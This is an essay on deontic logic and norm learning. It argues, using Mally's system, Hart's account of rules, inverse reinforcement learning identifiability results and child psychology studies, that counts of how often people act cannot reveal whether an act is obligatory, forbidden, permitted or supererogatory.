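# Why observed behaviour cannot distinguish obligation, permission, prohibition and supererogation

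## The four categories and what frequency data record

Under moral, legal and social norms, an act may be obligatory, forbidden, merely permitted or supererogatory, which means good but beyond duty. Philosophers call these deontic categories. An act's category determines whether doing it, or not doing it, is wrong. Children, newcomers to a country and computer programs that learn social rules often have little to go on except what other people do. But how often people do an act does not determine its category, since a common act may be a duty or only a habit. How far that claim holds depends on how the categories are defined and what the frequency data contain.

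Suppose Ana borrows a friend's car and agrees to return it by noon. Returning it by then is obligatory, and keeping it longer is forbidden. She can drive back by the ring road or through the town centre, and since neither route is morally better, each is merely permitted. Buying the friend dinner afterwards is supererogatory, because it would be good to do but not wrong to skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) opens with a similar case, in which the dinner is also "beyond the call".

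These verdicts depend on which norms apply. A hire company's contract may make a full battery obligatory where a loan between friends does not. An act can also be excusable without being permitted. If a bridge closes and Ana arrives at one o'clock, nobody should blame her, but keeping other people's cars past the agreed hour is still not permitted.

### The traditional definitions

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, usually takes obligation as basic and defines the rest from it. Write OB p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is a sentence such as "Ana returns the car by noon", and not-p for its denial. The traditional scheme, which goes back in Europe at least to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, then runs as follows:

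- p is permitted when not-p is not obligatory: not OB not-p.
- p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory: OB not-p.
- p is omissible when p is not obligatory: not OB p.
- p is optional when neither p nor not-p is obligatory: not OB p, and not OB not-p.

On these definitions, requiring an act is the same as forbidding its omission, so a duty to return the car by noon and a prohibition on keeping it past noon are the same norm.

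The definitions sort every act by whether p is obligatory and whether not-p is obligatory. If only p is, the act is obligatory. If only not-p is, the act is forbidden. If neither is, the act is optional. If both are, then Ana, for example, must return the car by noon and must also not return it by noon. Ruling out this last case requires an added principle that obligations never conflict: not (OB p and OB not-p). With that principle, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, which logicians call the traditional threefold classification.

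The no-conflict principle is the contestable part. Ana may have promised the car to the friend by noon and to her sister until evening. Some logicians conclude that obligations do conflict and build systems that allow it. Others keep the principle by using OB only for what duty requires once everything has been weighed, which is the usual assumption in work on supererogation. Ana then has at most one duty about where the car should be at noon, even if she cannot tell which promise takes priority.

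By the same principle, every obligatory act is also permitted. If returning the car is obligatory, then not returning it is not obligatory, which is what it means for returning it to be permitted. This sounds odd in conversation, because a speaker who tells Ana that she may return the car by noon seems to be offering her a choice.

The overlap between obligation and permission is easy to miss. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five 2024-generation language models simple inferences of this kind, and most did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". GPT-4o, for instance, classified the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" as invalid, because choosing implies an option. Many people would agree, and the test sentence is partly at fault, since "can choose to" does suggest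 a choice. But the models tended to classify the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" as valid, so their answers were inconsistent.

Calling an act "permitted" therefore rules out only one of the three categories, prohibition, and leaves open whether the act is obligatory or optional. Olson and Forbus (2022) give an example in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, which presents a program that learns norms from English sentences. A child on a first visit to a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and looks round to see whether anyone objects. Nobody does, which is evidence against a prohibition, but the child still cannot tell whether throwing shells on the floor is obligatory or optional. Olson and Forbus use Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that lets a learner assign belief to the pair "obligatory or optional" as a whole,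 without guessing how to divide it between the two.

### Merit, and the division of the optional

An act can be optional without being indifferent, though logicians and moral philosophers have often misread the formula for "optional" as "indifferent". In the car case, Ana has no duty to return the car with a full battery and no duty not to, so returning it fully charged is optional, but it is plainly better for her friend.

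In *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, McNamara considers all the courses of action in which a person does nothing wrong and ranks them by how much morally relevant good each one does. An act is optional if some of these courses include it and others leave it out. It is indifferent if every level of the ranking contains courses with the act and courses without it. Taking the ring road is indifferent, because whatever good Ana does by one road she could have done by the other. Fully charging the car is not indifferent if the best courses open to her all include it. Every indifferent act is therefore optional, but many optional acts are not indifferent, a point that the philosopher J. O. Urmson pressed in 1958 with cases of heroism.

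Supererogatory acts are optional, meaning that it is permissible to do them and permissible to omit them. An entry in The Encyclopedia of Heroism Studies reports an emerging consensus on this. But that definition also fits optional acts that are not supererogatory, so telling the two apart requires a concept from outside the vocabulary of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) locates this concept in the other half of moral language, which deals with goodness, ideals and virtue and, unlike a list of duties, has no fixed upper limit.

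The extra ingredient is usually called merit. On what McNamara calls the standard analysis, an act is supererogatory for a person if it is optional and the person would deserve praise for doing it but no blame for leaving it out. McNamara later revises this analysis, and some philosophers deny that praise is essential to supererogation, but the broad shape is enough to divide optional acts into two groups. Merit of this kind depends partly on motive. If Ana buys dinner only to get her friend drunk and take the car again, she deserves no praise, even though the dinner and the bill are the same. A thank-you dinner counts as supererogatory only on the wider of two definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which includes favours and courtesies. The narrow definition covers only acts of unusual moral merit, such as throwing oneself on a grenade to save others.

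Adding merit to the threefold classification gives four categories that do not overlap:

| Category | Is p obligatory? | Is not-p obligatory? | Special merit in doing p? | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Returning the car by noon |
| Forbidden | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Keeping the car past noon |
| Merely permitted | No | No | No | Taking the ring road |
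| Supererogatory | No | No | Yes | Buying dinner |

Merit distinguishes between the categories only in the last two rows, because people also earn praise for meeting hard duties. McNamara's example is a soldier on guard who holds her position under attack, at great risk. Her courage deserves praise, but holding the position is still her duty.

"Merely permitted" is something of a leftover category. It includes taking the ring road, which is indifferent, and going home without buying dinner, which is allowed but less good than what Ana could have done. It also includes some mildly inconsiderate acts, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait. Separating these requires more categories, and McNamara's own systems have up to twelve, or eighty-four when they include praise and blame.

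Research on artificial norm learners often uses fewer than four categories. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a learner can consider two kinds of norm. Prohibitions rule out certain effects at all times, and obligations require the learner to reach a goal within a set period after a triggering event. Returning a borrowed car by noon fits the definition of an obligation well. No norm mentions the ring road or the dinner, so this scheme does not distinguish between them.

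### What frequency data record

Frequency data are counts of how often people do or omit an act in a given kind of situation. Each entry lists a person, a situation and whether the person did the act. If n people were in the situation and able to do the act, and k of them did it, there are k acts, n − k omissions and a rate of k/n. An observer can calculate a separate rate for each person or group.

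A neighbour who logged 100 car loans on Ana's street might find that the car was back by noon in 90 of them, the driver came by the ring road in 60, and the borrower bought the lender dinner in 5. The log would not show whether the ten lenders whose cars weren't back by noon were angry, what anyone said when handing over the keys, or why most drivers preferred the ring road. It also would not show whether each act was obligatory, permitted, prohibited or supererogatory.

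The definition needs care in how it counts omissions. A borrower with no money did not buy dinner, but it would be misleading to count this together with the case of a borrower who had the money and went home. McNamara's longer essay *Deontic Logic* sets out two accounts of refraining. On the first, a person refrains from an act by bringing it about that she does not do it. On the second, which comes from the logician G. H. von Wright, she refrains if she is able to do the act and does not do it. The second account is enough for frequency data, which do not show whether the borrower considered dinner and decided against it or never thought of it.

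The wording of the entries can also let norms in unnoticed. "The borrower returned the car late" presupposes a deadline. Olson and Forbus correctly observe that cheating is quite common although few people would call it permissible, but anyone who can count cases of cheating already knows that there is a rule against it. An entry in a log of frequency data would have to record that a student copied answers from a neighbour's paper. Their program stores each norm's evaluation, such as "obligatory" or "impermissible", in one slot and its prevalence, on a five-step scale from "never" to "continuously", in another. Either slot can be filled while the other is empty. In their example, eating on the bus is rare and omissible, and "omissible" again covers two of the three traditional classes, the optional and the forbidden.

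In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) work with a record close to pure frequency data. Many earlier programs learned a norm from signals that someone had violated it, which is of little use where nearly everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method needs no such signals. It takes in "runs", the sequences of states that a system passes through while agents pursue their goals. In one run, for example, a traveller might get from Aberdeen to Paris without passing through London. The program also has a library of the plans open to the agents, so it can compare the traveller's route with the other routes available. The library adds information about what was possible, which a bare count lacks, but not about what anyone thought of the traveller's choice.

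Reactions to an act provide information that its frequency does not. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people judged how likely it was that an act was prohibited. They thought a prohibition less likely after seeing someone do the act, then more likely again after seeing someone else enforce the prohibition, although the act itself had not changed.

The claim that observed behaviour leaves the deontic category open concerns frequency data, which record only whether acts were done. Scolding, thanking and punishing are also behaviour in an ordinary sense, but the claim does not cover records that include them. If the neighbour on Ana's street began to note which lenders complained, the claim would no longer apply to the log.

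## Why frequencies do not fix the category: the argument step by step

Even fifty years of entries in the neighbour's log of car loans would not settle whether buying dinner is a duty, a habit or a kindness. The argument for this has five steps:

1. An act's deontic category does not entail that people do the act, and the fact that people do it does not entail any category.
2. How often people do an act depends on their inclination and opportunity as well as on norm pressure, the push towards or away from the act that comes from its category.
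3. Inclination and norm pressure can offset each other.
4. So an act in any category can occur at any frequency.
5. More data of the same kind do not help, because they only measure the same frequency more precisely.

Frequency data therefore underdetermine the category, because the same counts fit several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, so a critic has to reject one of the other steps or add an assumption about people or norms.

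### Unmet duties and broken prohibitions

Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. Both inferences fail if "obligatory" replaces "necessary" and "permitted" replaces "possible", because people violate obligations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and impermissible things happen.

A single late return is a counterexample to both inferences, because they are equivalent. Replacing p with not-p in the rule "if OB p, then p" gives "if OB not-p, then not-p", which is equivalent to "if p, then not OB not-p". By the traditional definitions, that means "if p, then p is permitted". So when Ana returns the car at one o'clock, she has failed to do something obligatory and has also done something that was not permitted.

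The usual semantics for deontic logic allows for this. In it, a sentence is obligatory when it is true in every acceptable world, meaning every way things could go that meets the norms in force. There must be at least one acceptable world, but the actual world need not be among them. Some logicians add the principle OB (if OB p, then p), which means roughly that people ought to meet their obligations. That principle is itself an obligation, so it does not imply that people do meet their obligations.

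The first formal system of deontic logic had no such room. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published it in 1926, and in 1939 Karl Menger proved that in this system a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* traces most of the trouble to Mally's first axiom. Under this axiom, if A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C. But Mally used the material conditional of ordinary propositional logic, on which "B implies C" is true whenever B is false or C is true, even if B and C are unrelated.

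Mally also assumes that something, U, is unconditionally obligatory. The collapse then follows from two short arguments. First, if Ana returns the car at one o'clock, then "U implies that Ana returns the car at one" is true because its second half is true. Obligation passes from U to the late return, so the late return is obligatory. Second, suppose that returning the car by noon is obligatory and Ana does not do it. "Ana returns the car by noon" is then false, so it implies anything, including not-U. U then requires its own negation by the first axiom, which another of Mally's axioms rules out. So if returning the car by noon is obligatory, Ana must have done it.

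In Mally's system the neighbour's log would be a complete record of duty. The 90 returns by noon would be obligatory, and so would the ten late ones. Nothing would be optional, because whether or not a driver took the ring road, what the driver did would be obligatory. Mally noticed some of these consequences, called them surprising and defended them as truths about "correct willing". Almost all later logicians agreed with Menger. One fairly small repair makes the system equivalent to standard deontic logic. It lets obligation pass from B to C only when logic alone proves that B implies C, and it drops one other axiom.

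Inferring "borrowers have to do it" from "90 borrowers in 100 did it" is a milder form of the same mistake as the collapse, which nobody now defends. Both are inferences from facts about what happened to an obligation, with no premise about norms.

### How inclination and norm pressure cancel out

A simple model makes steps 2 to 4 precise. Let u be people's inclination towards an act, meaning how strongly they would favour it if no norm applied, and let n be norm pressure. The probability that a person who is able to do the act does it is

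P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + n)).

When u + n is 0, half of people do the act, and the rate moves from 0% towards 100% as u + n increases. For illustration, set n at 0 for merely permitted acts, +3 for obligatory acts, −3 for forbidden acts and +1 for supererogatory acts. The value for supererogatory acts is lower than for obligatory ones because praise and ideals motivate people less than duty does.

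An observer finds that 2% of people do some act. Inverting the formula gives u + n = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. For a different act the rate is 95%, so u + n = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Every category fits either figure, given a suitable inclination. The table illustrates this with cases whose rates are rough guesses.

| Category | n | u at 2% | A possible case | u at 95% | A possible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
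| Merely permitted | 0 | −3.89 | Writing a shopping list with a fountain pen | 2.94 | Taking the lift to the tenth floor |
| Obligatory | +3 | −6.89 | Declaring babysitting cash to the tax office, where the law requires it | −0.06 | Stopping at a red light on an empty road |
| Forbidden | −3 | −0.89 | Parking in a disabled bay without a permit | 5.94 | Driving slightly over the speed limit on a clear motorway |
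| Supererogatory | +1 | −4.89 | Giving blood in a given year | 1.94 | Holding a door for someone whose hands are full |

The inclinations in the table are plausible. A value of −0.89 means that 29% of drivers would use the disabled bay if no rule reserved it, perhaps because it is close to the entrance. A value of 5.94 means that nearly everyone would drive at that speed if there were no limit. The duty to declare babysitting cash raises the share of people who tell the tax office from about one in a thousand to one in fifty. That is a twentyfold increase, but an observer sees only that hardly anyone declares the money.

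The result does not depend on the particular values of n. For any rate r between 0 and 1 and any norm pressure n, the inclination u = ln(r/(1 − r)) − n produces that rate. The model never produces a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, but a log with no instances of an act is consistent with any rate that is low enough.

Step 4 is a claim about what is possible, and some combinations are very unlikely. For example, nobody would reasonably expect to find a town where half the residents commit murder. That expectation rests on knowledge of what people want and how they respond to killing, which a count of murders does not contain.

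The recorded rate also depends on how many people had the opportunity to act. If only a share q of the people in the log were able to do the act, the recorded rate is q times the rate among those people. A recorded rate of 2% might mean that 4% were able to act and half of them did. Proper frequency data leave out people who were unable to act, but an observer often cannot tell who they were.

Ordinary people seem to accept step 2. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* reports an experiment in which 200 Americans judged two scenarios, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and one about dropping litter. Whatever they supposed the person wanted, they thought the person was more likely to return the tray, and less likely to litter, if a norm existed. Models with both norms and desires mostly predicted these judgements better than models with only one.

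The participants also thought that a norm changes what people want. Someone who lives with a tray-return norm may come to like returning trays. This complicates measuring u by asking people what they want, because inclination is what they would favour if no norm applied, and a wish created by the norm belongs to n.

### Why more counts do not help

If k people out of N do the act, the probability of that result is proportional to r^k × (1 − r)^(N − k), where r is the rate the model gives. Inclination (u) and norm pressure (n) affect r only through their sum, so raising u by 3 and lowering n by 3 does not change the probability of any possible data set. A larger N gives a more precise estimate of u + n, but no information about how that sum divides between u and n.

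Counting in more places does not solve the problem either. Ten towns give ten rates, but if each town has its own inclination, there are ten unknown values of u as well as the unknown n. An observer who could assume that inclination was the same everywhere would learn how much norm pressure differs between towns, but the counts support that assumption no more than the opposite one, that norm pressure is constant and inclination varies.

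A Bayesian learner can still favour one category over another, but only because of its priors, the probabilities it assigned before seeing the data. Suppose it starts by treating the four categories as equally likely and expects inclinations to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. After a very long series of observations, the rate settles at 2%. The learner then assigns a probability of 82% to "forbidden" and only 14% to "merely permitted". A second learner sees the same data but expects most acts of this sort to be unattractive, so it uses a mean of −4. It assigns 12% to "forbidden", 39% to "merely permitted", 35% to "supererogatory" and 14% to "obligatory".

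Both learners have used Bayes' rule correctly, and a million more observations at the same rate would leave them just as far apart. They disagree about how much people want to do such things, and the rarity of an act is stronger evidence that it is forbidden when the act is tempting. Priors on the categories matter just as much. If the first learner had started out thinking that prohibitions were a hundred times rarer than mere permissions, its final odds on "forbidden" against "merely permitted" would have been a hundred times lower.

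### What researchers can recover from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related problem in computer science, in which a learner tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each action in each state a number for its immediate worth to the agent, and the agent also values later rewards, at a discount. The learner sees the agent's choices and has to infer the reward function.

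The u + n model is the smallest case of this problem. It has one state, two actions (doing the act and not doing it), and an agent that usually but not always picks the better action. The difference in reward between the two actions is u + n. In larger problems, it may be impossible to infer even this difference from observed behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what one environment leaves open when the learner knows the agent's choice probabilities perfectly. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, γ for the discount factor and λ for the degree of randomness in the agent's choices. Now choose any function v that gives each state a number. The reward function

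f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × (average v of the next state) + v(s)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, whichever v was chosen. In an environment with ten states and three actions in each, there are thirty reward values to find. The choice probabilities supply only twenty independent numbers, so ten remain free. A driver who always turns onto the ring road may enjoy the ring road or may only like where it leads, and the turns alone do not show which.

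A second environment can remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues also proved that the learner can recover the reward function up to an added constant if two agents share that function but differ enough in their environments or in how heavily they discount the future. The constant does not matter, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change any choice.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar result for a learner that can choose the environments. They distinguish "representational" ambiguity, which concerns only the units and zero point of the reward scale, from "experimental" ambiguity, which arises because the agent has not faced the right choices. A small number of well-chosen environments can remove the experimental ambiguity. The scale stays unknown in their setting because their agents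 always take a best action, which doesn't show how much better that action is than the alternatives.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined these results without overturning them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so what a learner infers there may fail elsewhere. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward from the set of rewards that fit and gives guarantees for estimating it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set. New feedback can only shrink it, and the learner picks the option with the best worst-case result across the rewards that remain. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly presents a method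 that looks for a reward leading to roughly the same strategic behaviour, since finding the exact one can be impossible.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the most direct support for step 5. It proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of demonstrations grows. But the paper measures this error only by its effect on how well the reward fits the behaviour. In the u + n model, an error in the sum therefore soon shrinks, but an error that makes u too high and n too low by the same amount is measured as zero, however large it is, and no number of demonstrations will correct it.

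Rules make recovery even harder. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions and a rule that the agent may choose the second at most three quarters of the time, much as an employer might let staff work from home on at most three days in four. The second action is worth 2 more than the first, so without the rule the agent would choose it 1/(1 + e^−2) = 88% of the time. With the rule, the agent chooses it 75% of the time.

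An observer who does not know about the rule will calculate a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, which is too small. Even an observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, because an agent with a gap of 2, 4 or 10 would also stop at the 75% limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, under mild conditions, a constrained agent of this kind behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with a different reward. Here, the second action's value is lower by 0.90 in that different reward. In the u + n model, the 75% fits both an inclination of 2 with a norm pressure of −0.90 and an inclination of 1.10 with no norm. If the employer dropped the limit, staff of the first kind would work from home 88% of the time, while staff of the second kind would stay at 75%.

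Even a perfectly recovered reward would not separate u from n. A reward function represents everything that moves the agent, including both the pleasure of an act and any reluctance to break a rule. One person may stop at red lights because the law requires it and another because junctions make them nervous, and both can have the same reward function. Observing them in new environments helps only if either the law or the nervousness changes while the other stays fixed, and the observer needs evidence other than the choices to learn which one changed.

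All of these results also assume that the learner has the right account of how agents choose. If that account is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward may not be the agent's own. The u + n model has the same limitation. If people copy their neighbours, for instance, the sum calculated from the rate does not measure what each of them would choose alone.

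### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One reply is that most people follow most norms. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* relies on this by assuming that everyone violates the actual norms at a rate of at most ε. If ε is 10%, an act that 95% of people do cannot be forbidden, and an act that 2% do cannot be obligatory. An act that half of people do can be neither, so it must be optional.

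That helps, especially in the middle of the range, but at the extremes the assumption rules out only one of the four categories. The 95% act may still be obligatory, merely permitted or supererogatory, and these are the categories people most often need to tell apart when they see everybody doing something.

The assumption also works by limiting inclination. With n at −3, a forbidden act stays at or below 10% only if u is at most 0.80, so no more than 69% of people would do it if it were allowed. Many prohibitions meet that condition, but speed limits on clear motorways often do not. Checking whether people generally comply would require a list of the norms, which is what the learner is trying to find.

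Knowing people's inclinations would help much more. If u is −0.89 and the rate is 2%, n must be −3, and in the model the act is forbidden. Researchers in inverse constraint learning use this approach. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the learner already has the expert's reward function and searches for a constraint that explains why the expert does not simply maximise it.

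Even then, the learner may find something other than the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that such methods recover both the failures the expert must avoid and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. For example, a careful driver stays out of the last stretch before a cliff edge, where the brakes could no longer stop the car in time. An observer would conclude that the stretch itself is forbidden, although the driver only has to avoid going over the edge.

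For social norms, inclinations are rarely known well enough. Suppose an observer believes that 2% of people would do an act if no norm applied, when the true figure is 1%. That small error shifts the estimate of n by 0.70, most of the distance between "merely permitted" and "supererogatory" in the model. The best way to measure u would be to watch people where no norm applies to the act, but the observer must already know the norms of a place to choose it.

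The model also makes the observer's task easier than it really is by giving each category its own value of n. Many people feel only mild pressure to reply to a wedding invitation, although replying is a duty, while some volunteers feel strongly drawn to work that nobody could demand of them. An observer who knew n exactly would therefore still need a reason to infer the category from it.

Some methods use the variety among people as a substitute for knowing what each of them wants. Norms apply to everyone in a setting while tastes differ, so if people with very different tastes all avoid something, a norm may explain it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this on a small grid of grass, rock, water and plain tiles. Ten of the routes came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred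 rock. The program received the routes without labels showing which agent had taken them, and had to infer both sets of preferences and the tiles that neither agent could enter.

The program correctly marked the water tiles as off limits. It also marked some ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited, because they were not on the way to anything either wanted. Variety among people can therefore rule out one group's tastes as the explanation, but not tastes that all the groups share. The water in this experiment was also physically impassable, so the correct answers were cases of missing opportunity, and the test does not show that the program could distinguish a prohibition from a physical barrier.

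The last reply is that an observer should prefer the simplest hypothesis. In the u + n model, that advice is ambiguous, because two standards of simplicity each give a single answer but lead to different answers from the same data. If the simplest hypothesis is the one with the fewest norms, the observer chooses "merely permitted" at every rate and never discovers a norm. If it is the one with the least extreme inclination, the observer chooses "forbidden" at 2% and "obligatory" at 95%, as the table shows, and so takes rare acts to be forbidden and common ones to be obligatory.

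*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses simplicity more carefully. Among the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour, its method chooses one with a simple mathematical structure, such as a reward that is zero almost everywhere. This works well if the true reward has that structure, but the learner needs an independent reason to believe it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity fails more generally. They consider a learner that knows a person's behaviour completely and tries to separate what the person wants from how they turn wants into actions, including their biases. Here too, different pairs produce the same behaviour. A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision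 backwards.

A hypothesis counts as simpler here if a shorter computer program can describe it. The backwards pair is then about as simple as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd pairs are simpler than the sensible one, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave in this way. Watching the person in more environments does not help, since the absurd pairs fit there too. The proof is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could be the shortest in a language made for the purpose. The proof also separates wants from rationality, while the problem about norms is to separate inclination from norm pressure. But in both cases the behaviour determines only the combined result, and a general preference for simplicity does not recover the parts.

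Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", by which they mean assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that no amount of observation could supply. They add that people must already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Similarly, a visitor to a foreign city usually guesses correctly that stopping at a red light is a duty and taking the lift is not, although nearly everyone does both. This may be because the visitor already knows what traffic lights are for and how tiring ten flights of stairs would be.

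## Obligation and habit: when a common act looks required

The visitor who sees stopping at a red light as a duty and using the lift as a convenience is relying on something other than how many people do each. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this other basis in *The Concept of Law* (1961). People and computer programs that have only these counts often assume that common acts are required.

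### Hart on habits and rules

Hart compares going to the cinema on Saturday nights, which is only a habit, with the rule that men bare their heads when they enter a church. The two may be equally regular. A group has a habit if its members' behaviour coincides, and nobody need object if one of them stays at home. Where the group has a rule, people generally treat a deviation as a fault, and they put pressure on anyone who seems about to deviate.

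In a group with a rule, members criticise deviation and also accept the deviation as a good reason for the criticism. Criticism alone is not enough to make a rule, because people can criticise each other for anything. If a neighbour tells a man to take his hat off in church, the man needs no explanation beyond "you're wearing a hat", but if the neighbour tells him off for missing the cinema, "you weren't there" does not explain the criticism.

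Hart adds that at least some members must regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. They express this view in words such as "ought", "must" and "wrong". He calls this the internal point of view, and it does not require a feeling of compulsion. Chess players may feel nothing in particular when they move the queen, but they have a view about how everyone, including themselves, should move it.

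Suppose that 95% of a town's residents go to the cinema on Saturday night, and that 95% of the men who enter its church take their hats off. In the u + n model, the cinema-goers could have a strong inclination and no norm pressure, while the churchgoers have strong norm pressure and hardly any inclination. The cases differ in how people respond to the other 5%. Friends may ask a woman who stayed at home whether she was ill, but they will not think she owed them her attendance. Hart's marks of a rule are all reactions, reasons or attitudes, which frequency data do not include.

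Hart makes a similar point about traffic lights. An observer who only records what drivers do can learn that a red light is a sign that cars will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. The observer could predict the traffic perfectly without finding out that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

Not every social rule in Hart's sense imposes an obligation. He reserves that word for rules that people back with serious social pressure, which rules of etiquette and correct grammar usually lack. His account also applies best to rules that exist because a group follows them. In a postscript published after his death, he accepted that it does not explain morality. Beating prisoners could be wrong even in a town where nobody had ever criticised it.

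### How people move from "common" to "required"

In psychology, a descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) reviews evidence, under the heading "Common is right", that children and adults confuse the two.

The clearest cases involve children. In *So it is, so it shall be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016) invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, whose members differed in morally neutral ways, such as what they ate. Participants learned what each group did, but not what its members were supposed to do. They then judged individuals who broke the pattern, such as a Hibble who played with the toys that Glerks usually chose.

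Children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for a member of one group, a Hibble, to behave like a member of another, a Glerk. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, this tendency declined with age, and adults did not share it. Heyes reports that children who disapproved of a group member's unusual taste in music gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". "Not allowed" means prohibited, and if members are prohibited from departing from the group's music, they are obliged to stick to it.

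Three-year-olds can infer a norm without seeing a repeated pattern of behaviour. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. In the second, an adult pulled pieces of junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at them and did something pointless with them, such as dragging a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. Some children watched her do this for their benefit. Others saw a stranger do it at the next table, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!". A puppet that had been asleep then got a similar result in a different way.

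Each child had four chances to protest. On average, children protested 0.94 times after the demonstration and 0.81 times after the stranger's deliberate act, but 0.19 times after the accident. In the first experiment, where the adult took the objects from her own bag and some of them looked like real tools, the corresponding averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38. The movements were the same in the accident, so the children were responding to the adult's apparent intention.

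These results are weaker evidence for an inferred duty than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, children let the puppet carry on about four times in five, even after seeing a deliberate act, although Schmidt and colleagues think some may have been too shy to object. The researchers also counted both "You should not do it this way!" and a demonstration with the words "Like this!" as protest. A child who says "Like this!" may think the puppet has broken a rule, or may only be showing it a way that works.

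Most of the evidence on adults concerns approval. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used the implicit association test, a timed sorting task, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Participants also inferred that common behaviour was moral and that moral behaviour was common, and they confused the two when recalling what they had read. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that people consistently judged both selfish and generous behaviour to be more moral when it was common.

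In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), 2,671 adults across six studies rated behaviours, learned that either 20% or 80% of people did them, and rated them again. After learning the 80% figure, participants rated the behaviour as more moral and more approved of by others. The 20% figure lowered both ratings, but by less. Participants changed their beliefs about what other people consider moral more than their own moral beliefs. They also changed their minds more about fairness and conventions than about harm or personal preferences, so the effect of learning how common an act is depends on what people already believe about it.

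The adult studies support the claim that people take common acts to be good or acceptable, but they don't establish that adults take them to be obligatory. Approval covers supererogatory acts as well as duties. People may approve of giving blood more strongly after hearing that 80% of their neighbours do it, without thinking that the other 20% have done wrong. Deutchman and colleagues make a similar point about dessert, which people may think one should eat after dinner without thinking it immoral to skip. The inference from "common" to "required" is best documented in children.

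Tworek and Cimpian (2016), who ran five studies with 629 children and adults, offer one explanation for the adult step. They propose that people explain regularities mainly by the inherent features of the things involved. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day is more likely to think of the beauty of roses than of history or advertising. If beauty is the reason for the custom, giving roses seems a good thing to do.

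Surveys find the same association outside the laboratory, but they do not show which belief comes first. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyses answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries about eight questionable behaviours, such as casual sex and cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was frequent tended to find it easier to justify. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may have friends who do it, and so may overestimate how common it is.

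Heyes describes a study that avoids this difficulty because the participants had no earlier opinions. Adults learned about a fictional hunting tool, the "stagnar", from examples of different lengths, each with a note on how well it worked. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended on both the lengths they had seen most often and the lengths that were best for hunting. Heyes argues that this blending counts against the theory that people inherit a mental mechanism dedicated to rules, because information about what is merely average should not keep affecting such a mechanism throughout life.

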